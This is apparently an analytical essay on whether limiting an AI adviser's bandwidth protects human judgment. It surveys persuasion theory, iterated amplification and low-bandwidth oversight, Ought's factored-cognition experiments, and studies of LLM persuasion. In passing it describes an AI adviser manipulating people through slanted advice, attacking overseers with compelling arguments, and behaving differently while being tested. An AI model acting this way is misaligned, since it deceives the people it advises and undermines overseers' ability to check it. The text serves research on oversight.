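Credit ratings are a real-world channel of only a few bits. Aybas and Turkel cite a study by the economists Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors in slices) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, a major rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5% of each deal, although only 63.4% qualified under its own model. Of the AAA slices issued before April 2007, only 1.3% met the agency's published standard for default risk at that grade, and 92.5% met only the standard for the grade below. Investors received a few letters per slice, and those letters were enough to mislead them about the risk.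 The pattern fits a sender that stretches its best category as far as it can, though it doesn't prove that the agency reasoned this way.

### Many decisions through one narrow channel

A cap can also be tighter than one bit per decision if the adviser has to cover many decisions in one short message. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, give the example of a firm that wants investors to fund as many of its projects as possible. Half of the projects are good, and the investors fund a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With one binary message per project, the firm can get 4/7 (57%) of its projects funded.

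Now suppose the firm has only half as many messages as projects. It could ignore half of the projects and report on the rest, which gets 2/7 (29%) of all projects funded. It does better by pairing the projects and sending one message per pair. It sends "good" whenever both projects are good, and one time in six when exactly one is. Each project in a recommended pair is then good with probability 7/8, and the firm gets a third of its projects funded. By grouping more and more projects together, it can approach 52%, so halving the channel ultimately reduces the share funded very little.

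Le Treust and Tomala prove that a limit of this kind exists for any such problem, including when noise garbles some of the messages. For decisions with two possible states, their constraint is

$$H(g_0) - \sum_m \lambda_m H(g_m) \;\le\; c$$

Here $g_0$ is the probability of guilt (or of a good project) before the message, $g_m$ is the probability after message $m$, and $\lambda_m$ is how often $m$ is sent. The entropy $H(g) = -g\log_2 g - (1-g)\log_2(1-g)$ measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. The left side is the average uncertainty the messages remove, and $c$ is the channel's capacity per decision. No sender can do better than the best scheme that satisfies this constraint. With enough decisions tied together, a sender can get as close to that scheme as it likes.

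Applied to the courtroom, the formula shows that slanted advice needs less room than honest advice. Before the report, the judge's uncertainty is $H(0.3) = 0.88$ bits per case. An honest report removes all of it. The slanted report leaves her completely uncertain about 60% of defendants, so it removes only $0.88 - 0.60 = 0.28$ bits. One can then compare the prosecutor with an honest reporter who has the same capacity and uses it to make the judge right as often as possible:

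| Capacity per case | Convictions with a slanted reporter | Judge is right, slanted reporter | Judge is right, honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 bits | 42% | 70% | 77% |
| 0.28 bits | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.88 bits or more | 60% | 70% | 100% |

The argument for caps works only if honest help requires less capacity than manipulation. In this example, it requires about three times as much. Reducing the capacity from 0.88 bits to 0.28 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, but it makes the honest reporter wrong in about one case in seven. Caps below 0.28 bits reduce convictions, but the judge is still right only 70% of the time.

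Close decisions take even less information to tip. If 49% of defendants were guilty, a judge without a report would still acquit everyone. A slanted report could get 98% of all defendants convicted using only about 0.02 bits per defendant. An honest report would need almost a full bit per defendant.

A very small capacity limits how far beliefs can move. According to an inequality that Le Treust and Tomala use, one bit spread over 100 yes/no questions can shift a person's probabilities by at most about six percentage points on average. Six points will rarely matter if the person is nowhere near changing their mind on most of the questions, but someone who is torn about eating meat may be only one point from changing theirs.

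Helpful messages can also be very short. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) studies a mediator who knows what a buyer would pay and gives the seller a hint before the seller names a price. Suppose there are twelve buyers, of whom two would pay at most $1, one $2, two $3 and seven $4. Without a hint, the seller charges $4 and loses five customers. The mediator could reveal each buyer's exact value with two bits, but one bit is enough. The mediator gives the two $1 buyers, the $2 buyer and one of the $4 buyers one label, and everyone else the other. The seller then earns as much by charging the first group $1 as $4, and as much by charging the second group $3 as $4. If the seller picks the lower price each time, all twelve buy.

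In general, with $n$ possible values, a number of labels proportional to $\log n$ is enough to achieve nearly all of the possible combined benefit to buyer and seller. But if the goal is to maximise the seller's revenue, $M$ labels may achieve only a share proportional to $M/n$ of the revenue possible with full information. The loss from capping the number of labels therefore depends on the goal. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that, in persuasion problems generally, finding even a roughly optimal scheme for a limited number of messages is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. This offers little protection in small cases, since the prosecutor's scheme, for example, takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

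### If the adviser can't commit, or the person is credulous

The prosecutor's success depends on having to report whatever the investigation finds. If he could say anything, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. A formula for this case in Aybas and Turkel's appendix confirms this. Without commitment, a sender can secure only the payoff from its least successful message, because it would never send that message if another one did better. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty must average 30% across messages, so at least one message must leave it at 30% or below, where she acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so their 60% conviction rate is the most any prosecutor could achieve with this judge.

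*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models the case in between, where an official report is sometimes genuine and sometimes replaced by whatever a leader wants to say, and the reader can't tell which. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor doesn't need the judge to trust him completely, but there is a sharp cut-off. If the report is genuine with probability $x$, at least a fraction $1-x$ of innocent defendants get the result "guilty". The judge still convicts on that result if no more than three in seven innocent defendants get it, so the prosecutor still gets his 60% conviction rate as long as $x$ is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, the judge's belief in guilt never reaches 50% and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

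An AI adviser can be committed in a similar sense without promising anything, because training fixes how it tends to answer each kind of question. People who test it on enough cases can learn the pattern, unless it behaves differently during tests. To slant its answers as precisely as the prosecutor does, it also has to know what the other person already believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the true share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A report designed for one end of that range would work badly at the other. An adviser that has talked with someone for months has to guess much less about what that person believes.

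The judge in all of these examples is also unusually hard to fool. She is what Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, describes as a fully rational receiver: someone who understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. She knows exactly how slanted the prosecutor's advice is, so his influence barely counts as manipulation in the sense of misleading someone. She can't end up worse off on average than if she had ignored him, which is why she never falls below 70%.

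A credulous judge, however, can do much worse with a one-bit report than with no report. If she takes every report to be honest, the prosecutor can design an investigation that always returns "guilty", and she will convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. She could discover the slant by checking old reports against what later came to light about the defendants, but someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong has no such record to check.

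## Splitting a question so that each person sees only a small piece

A tight cap makes an answer safer by leaving out most of its content. But if many people share the work, each can read very little while the group takes in a lot. This idea comes from iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. A person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. Researchers then train a new assistant to do alone what the person and the old assistants did together. The person gets copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, the stronger AI is supposed to be safe because everything it does comes from human supervision.

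An AI trained to imitate a person can inherit that person's weaknesses too. An argument or a threat that makes the person stop judging sensibly would probably do the same to the AI. Extra copies don't help, since ten copies that all read the same argument would all go wrong together. A corrupted copy could also pass the attack on to the others.

### Why small pieces might be safe

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He measures a question's complexity in bits, the same measure used for selection pressure. A question is more complex the less likely an ordinary source is to produce it. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let $k_0$ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further. If $k_0$ is below $k_A$, the group can keep splitting a question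 until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack, so no member sees an attack. An attack on the whole group then has to be more complex than $k_A$. Christiano hopes that building groups out of groups will raise the required complexity until nobody could feasibly find an attack.

The argument needs five things:

1. a procedure for splitting questions
2. a suitable definition of complexity
3. a reason to think that every question above $k_0$ splits into strictly simpler pieces
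4. a reason to think that every question below $k_0$ is safe
5. a reason to think that the group behaves well if all its members do

Christiano has a partial argument that the pieces get simpler. Suppose that half the time, the ordinary source picks a random question and then picks one of the $N$ pieces that it splits into. If the piece $Q'$ can come from any of the questions $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, its probability is at least

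$$\mu(Q') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The piece is therefore simpler than the question it came from if that question contributes less than $1/(2N)$ of the sum. With 16 pieces per question, the limit is 1/32, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about the original question. "Do injured fish stop feeding?" probably leaves out that much, because someone drafting fishing rules or keeping an aquarium could ask it as easily as someone worried about eating fish. "Is it wrong to kill animals for food I could do without?" reveals the original question, so it may be no simpler.

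It is also unclear whether a group of sensible people behaves sensibly. Suppose someone splits "What does the user want me to do?" into "What does the user value?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" The answer to the first question is only a rough description of the user's values, so the action that scores highest on it may be one the user would hate, even though both questions look harmless. Whoever splits the question has to recognise such problems. Christiano thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this today, but he is mostly counting on theoretical progress.

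### How small the pieces have to be

Christiano's two guesses, $10^8$ inputs as probably safe and $10^{30}$ as probably unsafe, correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. He doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. William Saunders, the author of the Plan Criticism entry in Armstrong's contest, worked out how much of various kinds of input would fit:

| Kind of input | $10^8$ possibilities | $10^{30}$ possibilities |
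|---|---|---|
| Image with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

The row for typical English assumes about 2.6 bits per word. With Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, the limits would be closer to 5 and 18 words. In both cases, the safer limit is long enough for the question "Do fish feel pain?" but too short to include the evidence needed to answer it.

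People can test whether simple questions are safe by reading a lot of them. Christiano calculates that someone who reads one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year. Ten people would read about two million a year, so 100 million questions would take them 50 years. He still calls the test easy, because he suspects that even slightly selective testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If his guess is right, the job would take between 18 days and five years. Testing $10^{30}$ questions this way would be infeasible even if it went 1,000 times faster.

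Finding no attacks in a test would not rule them out. If 100 million random questions contain none, the true rate is probably below three in 100 million, so a group that works through a billion pieces could still encounter as many as 30. Christiano would deal with such rare accidents by having several copies do the same work and outvote the one that fails, which only helps if the failure doesn't spread.

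### Understanding a message that nobody reads

Christiano proposed splitting questions through a procedure called meta-execution. Each person gets a short message in which placeholders stand in for the longer parts, so nobody sees the whole input. For each placeholder, another copy of the person has seen the missing part and can answer questions about it.

Christiano imagines someone who stops judging sensibly whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". If an adviser sends a sentence containing the phrase, meta-execution works roughly like this:

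1. One copy receives "the sentence with list of words [x]", and each word goes to a different copy, who sees only that word.
2. By asking those copies questions, the group works out that the sentence asserts that [x] has the property [y].
3. It then finds that [y] means "does not have the property [z]", and that [z] means "is currently doing [w]".

The group now understands the sentence, although nobody has read the phrase. The phrase could still turn up later, because the copies write messages to each other as they work. Christiano wants them to vary their wording at random so that an attacker can't easily make them write a particular unusual phrase. He accepts that this can't protect someone who fails when they read a phrase as ordinary as "one more".

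An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to guard against. A very capable AI might find an argument that convinces people whether or not its conclusion is true, even if they understand each word separately. Somebody eventually has to judge the argument. In meta-execution, that person would get a question such as "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and would try to answer it without unpacking all three at once.

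Christiano hopes this exposes bad arguments, because he thinks people would object to how those arguments persuade them. If you learned exactly how an argument persuaded you, without hearing the argument itself, and then thought that it shouldn't have, something went wrong. Believing a claim because each step followed from the one before passes this check, but believing it because the speaker seemed so upset does not. An attacker could look for an argument that passes the check, and whose check passes a further check, and so on without end. Christiano finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and thinks such an argument may well be convincing for good reasons. He considers it much more likely that people can't evaluate arguments this way at all and will have to go back to reading them.

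He later wrote in a note added to the proposal that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

### An overseer that a lookup table could replace

Saunders thought that many people who found iterated amplification plausible were picturing the wrong kind of overseer. They imagined what he called a high-bandwidth overseer, who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task, reads whatever seems relevant and delegates the rest. Christiano's security argument requires a low-bandwidth overseer. The limit on what this overseer sees applies to helpers' replies as well as the original question, though the overseer can forward material without looking at it.

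Since the set of permitted inputs is finite, people can write down the overseer's response to each one and use the table in place of the overseer. At 30 seconds per entry, a table with 100 million entries would take about 400 person-years to write, which would be expensive but not absurd. Saunders concludes that if a huge number of lookups in one fixed table couldn't accomplish a task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't either. The low-bandwidth version contains no large group of thoughtful people talking things over, which removes an easy reason for optimism about it.

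A table has advantages for protecting judgment. It can't get tired, take offence or grow attached to an adviser, and people can inspect any entry before they rely on it. But everything useful it does has to come from how the entries combine.

### Knowledge that needs the whole in view

Wei Dai, one of the winners of Armstrong's contest, pointed out that some abilities can't be split into small tasks. A translator has learned from thousands of examples how a French sentence should sound in English, but can't explain most of this knowledge and can only use it by reading the whole sentence. If twenty people each see one word, none of them can use that knowledge.

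Christiano accepts this and proposes to keep splitting tasks even as the translations get worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

Dai extended the example to the scheme itself, which depends on people having some sense of what it means to help someone while leaving them in control. That sense may be tacit too, in which case splitting questions could destroy what the scheme is meant to preserve.

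Christiano has two replies. One is that the group doesn't need to have the expertise itself as long as it knows how to use outside experts, for example by hiring a translator and treating the translation with suitable caution. He admits that this isolates the problem more than it solves it. The translator still reads the whole text, and can be misled by it or mislead others about it.

The other reply is that some abilities only look indivisible. Recognising a cat in a photograph feels like a single act, and nobody can do it by looking at one pixel. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what an image shows in front of a judge who can't see it. One player says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, that player says two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The argument continues until the players disagree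 about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at. Christiano thinks the honest player wins this game quite easily, which would mean a group can classify images even if each member sees almost none of the image.

The game depends on every dispute about the image eventually coming down to pixels that a person can check at a glance. A dispute about whether a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a meal doesn't break down into anything so easy to check. People who disagree about the whole question may disagree just as much about its smallest piece.

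Science raises a similar doubt. If researchers had to hand over their work after a short time, each might spend that time catching up on the previous person's work and add nothing. Christiano answered that people can split among themselves anything they can formalise, including calculus. On this view, intuition is mostly a faster way to reach what formal steps would also reach. This is a good answer for calculus, but nobody has formalised how a sensible person decides between moral arguments.

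For this reason Saunders thinks a low-bandwidth overseer would need a lot of philosophy done in advance. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason about hard philosophical questions, in steps small enough for the table, before an AI could learn it from them. A high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of the considerations and use their judgment. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to have to write the answers to philosophical questions into the table, but he thinks it might need to capture how people answer them. If amplification works well, he sees about a 50% chance that its core reasoning will be something people explicitly understand, and a 50% chance that it will be messy and learned from them.

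Another objection is that nobody would use such a system. Evan Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, because developers who let their systems read freely would end up with more capable ones. He would rather filter out strange inputs and let the overseer read everything else. This keeps tacit knowledge usable, but a person or a program then has to recognise attacks, which the bandwidth cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

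### What happened when people tried it

In 2018 Ought, a non-profit research group, began presenting a project called Factored Cognition to AI researchers. The project would use human participants to test whether a group can do complex thinking if each member has very little context. For these experiments, Ought (2018) built Mosaic, a web app in which people answer questions by asking further questions.

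In a related experiment led by Ben Goldhaber that autumn, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each player had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours should have been enough to solve quite a few more. However, the players were inexperienced, and Goldhaber did not run a proper comparison. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem and missed a mistake in one line of code. One participant recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what others had tried, and making the most progress when someone had left a step that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

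Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a switch from producing answers in pieces to checking them in pieces. In the checking version, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read the review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge, who faced the same two experts and the same limit. The experts could say what they liked but couldn't misquote the review.

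Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that splitting questions this way works reliably. Participants didn't discover good strategies by playing, and their careless mistakes could let the dishonest expert win. The number of questions also grew very quickly. One case ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Later versions followed only one branch of the questions, which the two experts chose together.

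At one bit per character, even the 650 characters given to these judges carry about 650 bits, more than six times the amount Christiano considers probably unsafe. The experiment therefore showed some drawbacks of splitting, but its pieces were too large to test the protection that splitting is supposed to provide.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims that each had their own quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each participant saw one step of this argument without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The claim passed only if every step did. The analysis used 2,722 judgments. With the settings that worked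 best, the results were:

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The group accepted more of the true claims when people checked the evidence in pieces than when they saw only the claim, but it still rejected more than half of the true claims and accepted one or two false ones. The researchers picked the settings after seeing the data, and with two other reasonable settings, accuracy for the longest arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't show whether arguments with subclaims did better than those without.

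The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim that got through was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers to someone who sees only those words. The full review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation from it does. The expert on the other side knew the claim was false but could not show it.

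For eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, participants had not noticed that evidence was missing. Among the twelve true claims that failed, the most common problem was evidence that the review gave only indirectly. One review, for example, describes at length the small humiliations the film's heroine puts up with. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the critic likes the film, but hardly any sentence does so on its own. This is the translation problem again, in a task that most adults can do easily if they read the page.

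Requiring every step to pass can still let through an argument that is probably wrong. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 33%. Someone who saw the whole argument might hesitate, but each participant sees only one step, which is probably right.

### Why the experiments stopped

When Evans (2020) announced these results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researchers expected larger arguments and better instructions to improve the results. Dai later asked in the comments whether this was the final update, since they didn't seem very conclusive and he could find nothing newer.

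In a public question session in August 2022, Ought explained why it had moved on. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was too hard. Their findings also seemed unlikely to hold in real use. By then Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits questions among language models.

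Some questions split well, such as whether a study was double-blind. Elicit might narrow this first to whether the participants knew which treatment they received, then to whether there was a placebo, and finally to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. A small model can answer the last question and point to the words that support its answer.

The human experiments don't refute iterated amplification, because its supporters expect it to need an enormous number of pieces, far more than 22 people can work through, with AI systems doing nearly all the work. But if a small group's failure doesn't count against the idea, experiments with small groups can't do much to test it.

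### Newer tests with AI doing the splitting

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people make safety-related judgments, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. In one condition, a model split each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and answered the rest themselves. They also saw the whole task, so the experiment tested splitting a task without restricting what each person sees.

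The majority verdict of three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that the model itself got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, as their mistakes became more like the model's. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues warn that they compared conditions without establishing cause and effect. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes that splitting protects judgment, because an adviser that divides up a question also chooses the pieces and can put its own answer into each one.

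Other results show almost no benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways of combining a model's answers with those of people who had worked on subtasks, using nine datasets. The best one beat the model alone by 0.3 percentage points. Combining the model's answers with those of people who had received no help gained just as much.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests why splitting often disappoints. Some pieces of a hard question are matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Splitting helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

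Another option is to divide people by expertise and leave the question whole. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes this for tasks that are hard to split into parts. A specialist who can't say which answer is right can often say that a particular answer is wrong, and an AI can learn from many such rejections. This approach uses each specialist's tacit knowledge but doesn't limit what they read.

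### The meat question in pieces

Suppose someone who is unsure about eating meat asks an AI adviser for its best argument and has a few dozen helpers each check a small part of it. One helper gets a paragraph from a biology paper and the question "Does this paragraph report that injured fish stop feeding?" Another gets a table of land use. The method works well for these pieces because the helpers don't know what their answers are for, so they have no conclusion to defend. If the adviser has included a harrowing story about a slaughterhouse, no helper reads enough of it to get upset.

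The adviser can still mislead them by letting a word change its meaning between pieces. Its argument might run:

1. Causing needless suffering is wrong.
2. Farming makes animals suffer.
3. People can live without meat, so this suffering is needless.
4. Eating meat is therefore wrong.

The helpers who check the first and third steps may both agree, though one takes "needless" to mean "for no reason at all" and the other takes it to mean "not required for survival". The helper who checks whether the conclusion follows sees only placeholders and finds the argument valid. Anyone who read the four lines together could ask whether enjoying a meal counts as a reason. The person could send every helper a definition of "needless", but that would make the pieces longer, and the person would have to know in advance which word would cause trouble.

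Weighing the answers is harder. "How much does a chicken's suffering count against the pleasure of eating it?" is short enough for a helper to read, but the helper can answer it only by intuition. Discussing such cases, Christiano worries that some intuitions are badly unreliable and that an adversary could make the whole argument rest on one of them. Asking more helpers would show how much their intuitions differ, as it did with the film reviews, but not whose are right.

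At the end, the person gets back a verdict and perhaps a few words of explanation. To understand it, they have to read the pieces themselves. Unlike a lookup table, which starts afresh with every question, a person remembers what they have read. After a hundred pieces of 27 bits each, they have taken in 2,700 bits, which is nearly a page of English and far more than Christiano would call safe.

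## Whether shorter messages and fewer turns persuade less

A few bits can sway someone in principle, but an AI adviser's replies are often hundreds of words long. A practical limit would shorten those replies, reduce their number or keep personal information from the adviser. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in exchanges ranging from a one-bit verdict to a 15-minute conversation. Most of their experiments assign the AI a position and measure how far people's views move towards it. This measure includes persuasion by good arguments as well as by manipulation, so a limit that lowers it may be blocking both.

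### One answer at a time

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each judgment, they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI gave no reasons, and each of its answers carried one bit.

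In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested slightly longer messages on 1,138 US voters. The voters read short, neutral biographies of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing. They then asked a simulated voice assistant one, four or six questions, with the number assigned at random. In the main groups, every answer favoured the same candidate. In one answer, the assistant said that this candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other voters heard the same answer with the names swapped. In the control groups, the answers favoured each candidate in turn, or a randomly chosen one if there was only one answer.

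| Slanted answers heard | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Change in the control group | People who noticed a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 7.1% | 40.7% |

The increases are relative to the number of people who preferred that candidate beforehand. If half of a group initially preferred the candidate, one slanted answer would raise the share to about 72%, and six to about 83%. On a finer scale from −5 to +5, preferences moved by 1.1 points after one answer, 2.4 after four and 2.5 after six, so the last two answers added almost nothing.

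A cap of one answer would have prevented part of the shift, but it would also have made the bias much harder to notice. It is unclear whether noticing the bias reduces the shift. People who noticed it shifted far less than the others after four answers (21.7% against 75.0%), but only slightly less after six (63.3% against 67.4%). The assistant could also hide its bias by giving one answer for the other side. When the second of four answers favored the other side, only 5.1% of people noticed a bias, and the increase in votes was still 59.2%.

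These voters had no opinion to defend, so the effects are probably much larger than they would be for someone who has eaten meat for decades.

An AI can also suggest a few words at a time while people write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

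*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias didn't help.

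*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI suggestions evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. Length may still matter, since *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more. But a cap on the AI's words alone would not prevent much of this effect, because the person does most of the writing.

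### Advice with and without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* compared one sentence of advice with the same sentence followed by an argument. Its 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The advice came from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then thought pushing was right.

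| Source and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The results with an argument closely match those of an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 63% and 25% thought pushing was right after ChatGPT's advice. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so the results show the gap between opposite recommendations but not how far each one moved people. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall the advice and its source, which removed inattentive people and probably made the gap look larger.

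Removing the argument also made the message shorter, so this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of length. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) kept the length the same. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to a stranger for $300. In their third study, 663 people rated what should be done, exchanged messages with an AI and then read its advice to choose the selfish option. The advice came with good reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and resent a low price.

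The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Good reasons made no detectable difference, but absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong.

The adviser's record didn't seem to matter either. In the second study, with 490 people, one version of the AI had earlier given useless advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated it much less trustworthy than a version that had always been sensible, but its later advice was just as persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still adjusted their moral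 judgments towards the AI's advice.

A word limit that removes the reasons would therefore have given people no protection in these experiments. It would also have removed absurd reasons, which served as a warning, although a capable manipulator would be unlikely to offer them. Landes and colleagues mention how odd it is to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so, but a person whose adviser can send only a verdict has no better basis for belief.

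### One message or a conversation

A single AI-written message can shift political opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of persuasion experiments, cites one in which reading a message by GPT-4 increased support for a policy compared with reading nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons of AI and human persuasion and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

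Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared single messages with conversations. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with an AI that was trying to persuade them or reading a 200-word message. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

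A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than the message did, which made it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to a conversation or a message, so the difference is real. But the conversations were also longer and took more time, so the experiment doesn't show whether interaction, length or time mattered. They also note that their result contrasts with those of smaller recent studies.

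Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some exchanged at least five messages with a model that argued for one side, while others turned over cards with equally one-sided information. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied by topic and country. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not consistently predict its success.

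In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single openly persuasive conversation moved people's views ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

A one-message cap might become more valuable as models grow. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others found diminishing returns to model size when the AI could send only one political message. In the 2025 conversations, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale may increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages. But among models that AI companies had trained further with their own methods, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points, a larger gap than a hundredfold increase in computation would be expected to produce.

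### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In the same experiments, the AI received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Conversations with this instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

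Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so an instruction could also have increased persuasion in some other way. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few instructions the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

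The extra claims were less reliable. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly when it was instructed to use facts, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

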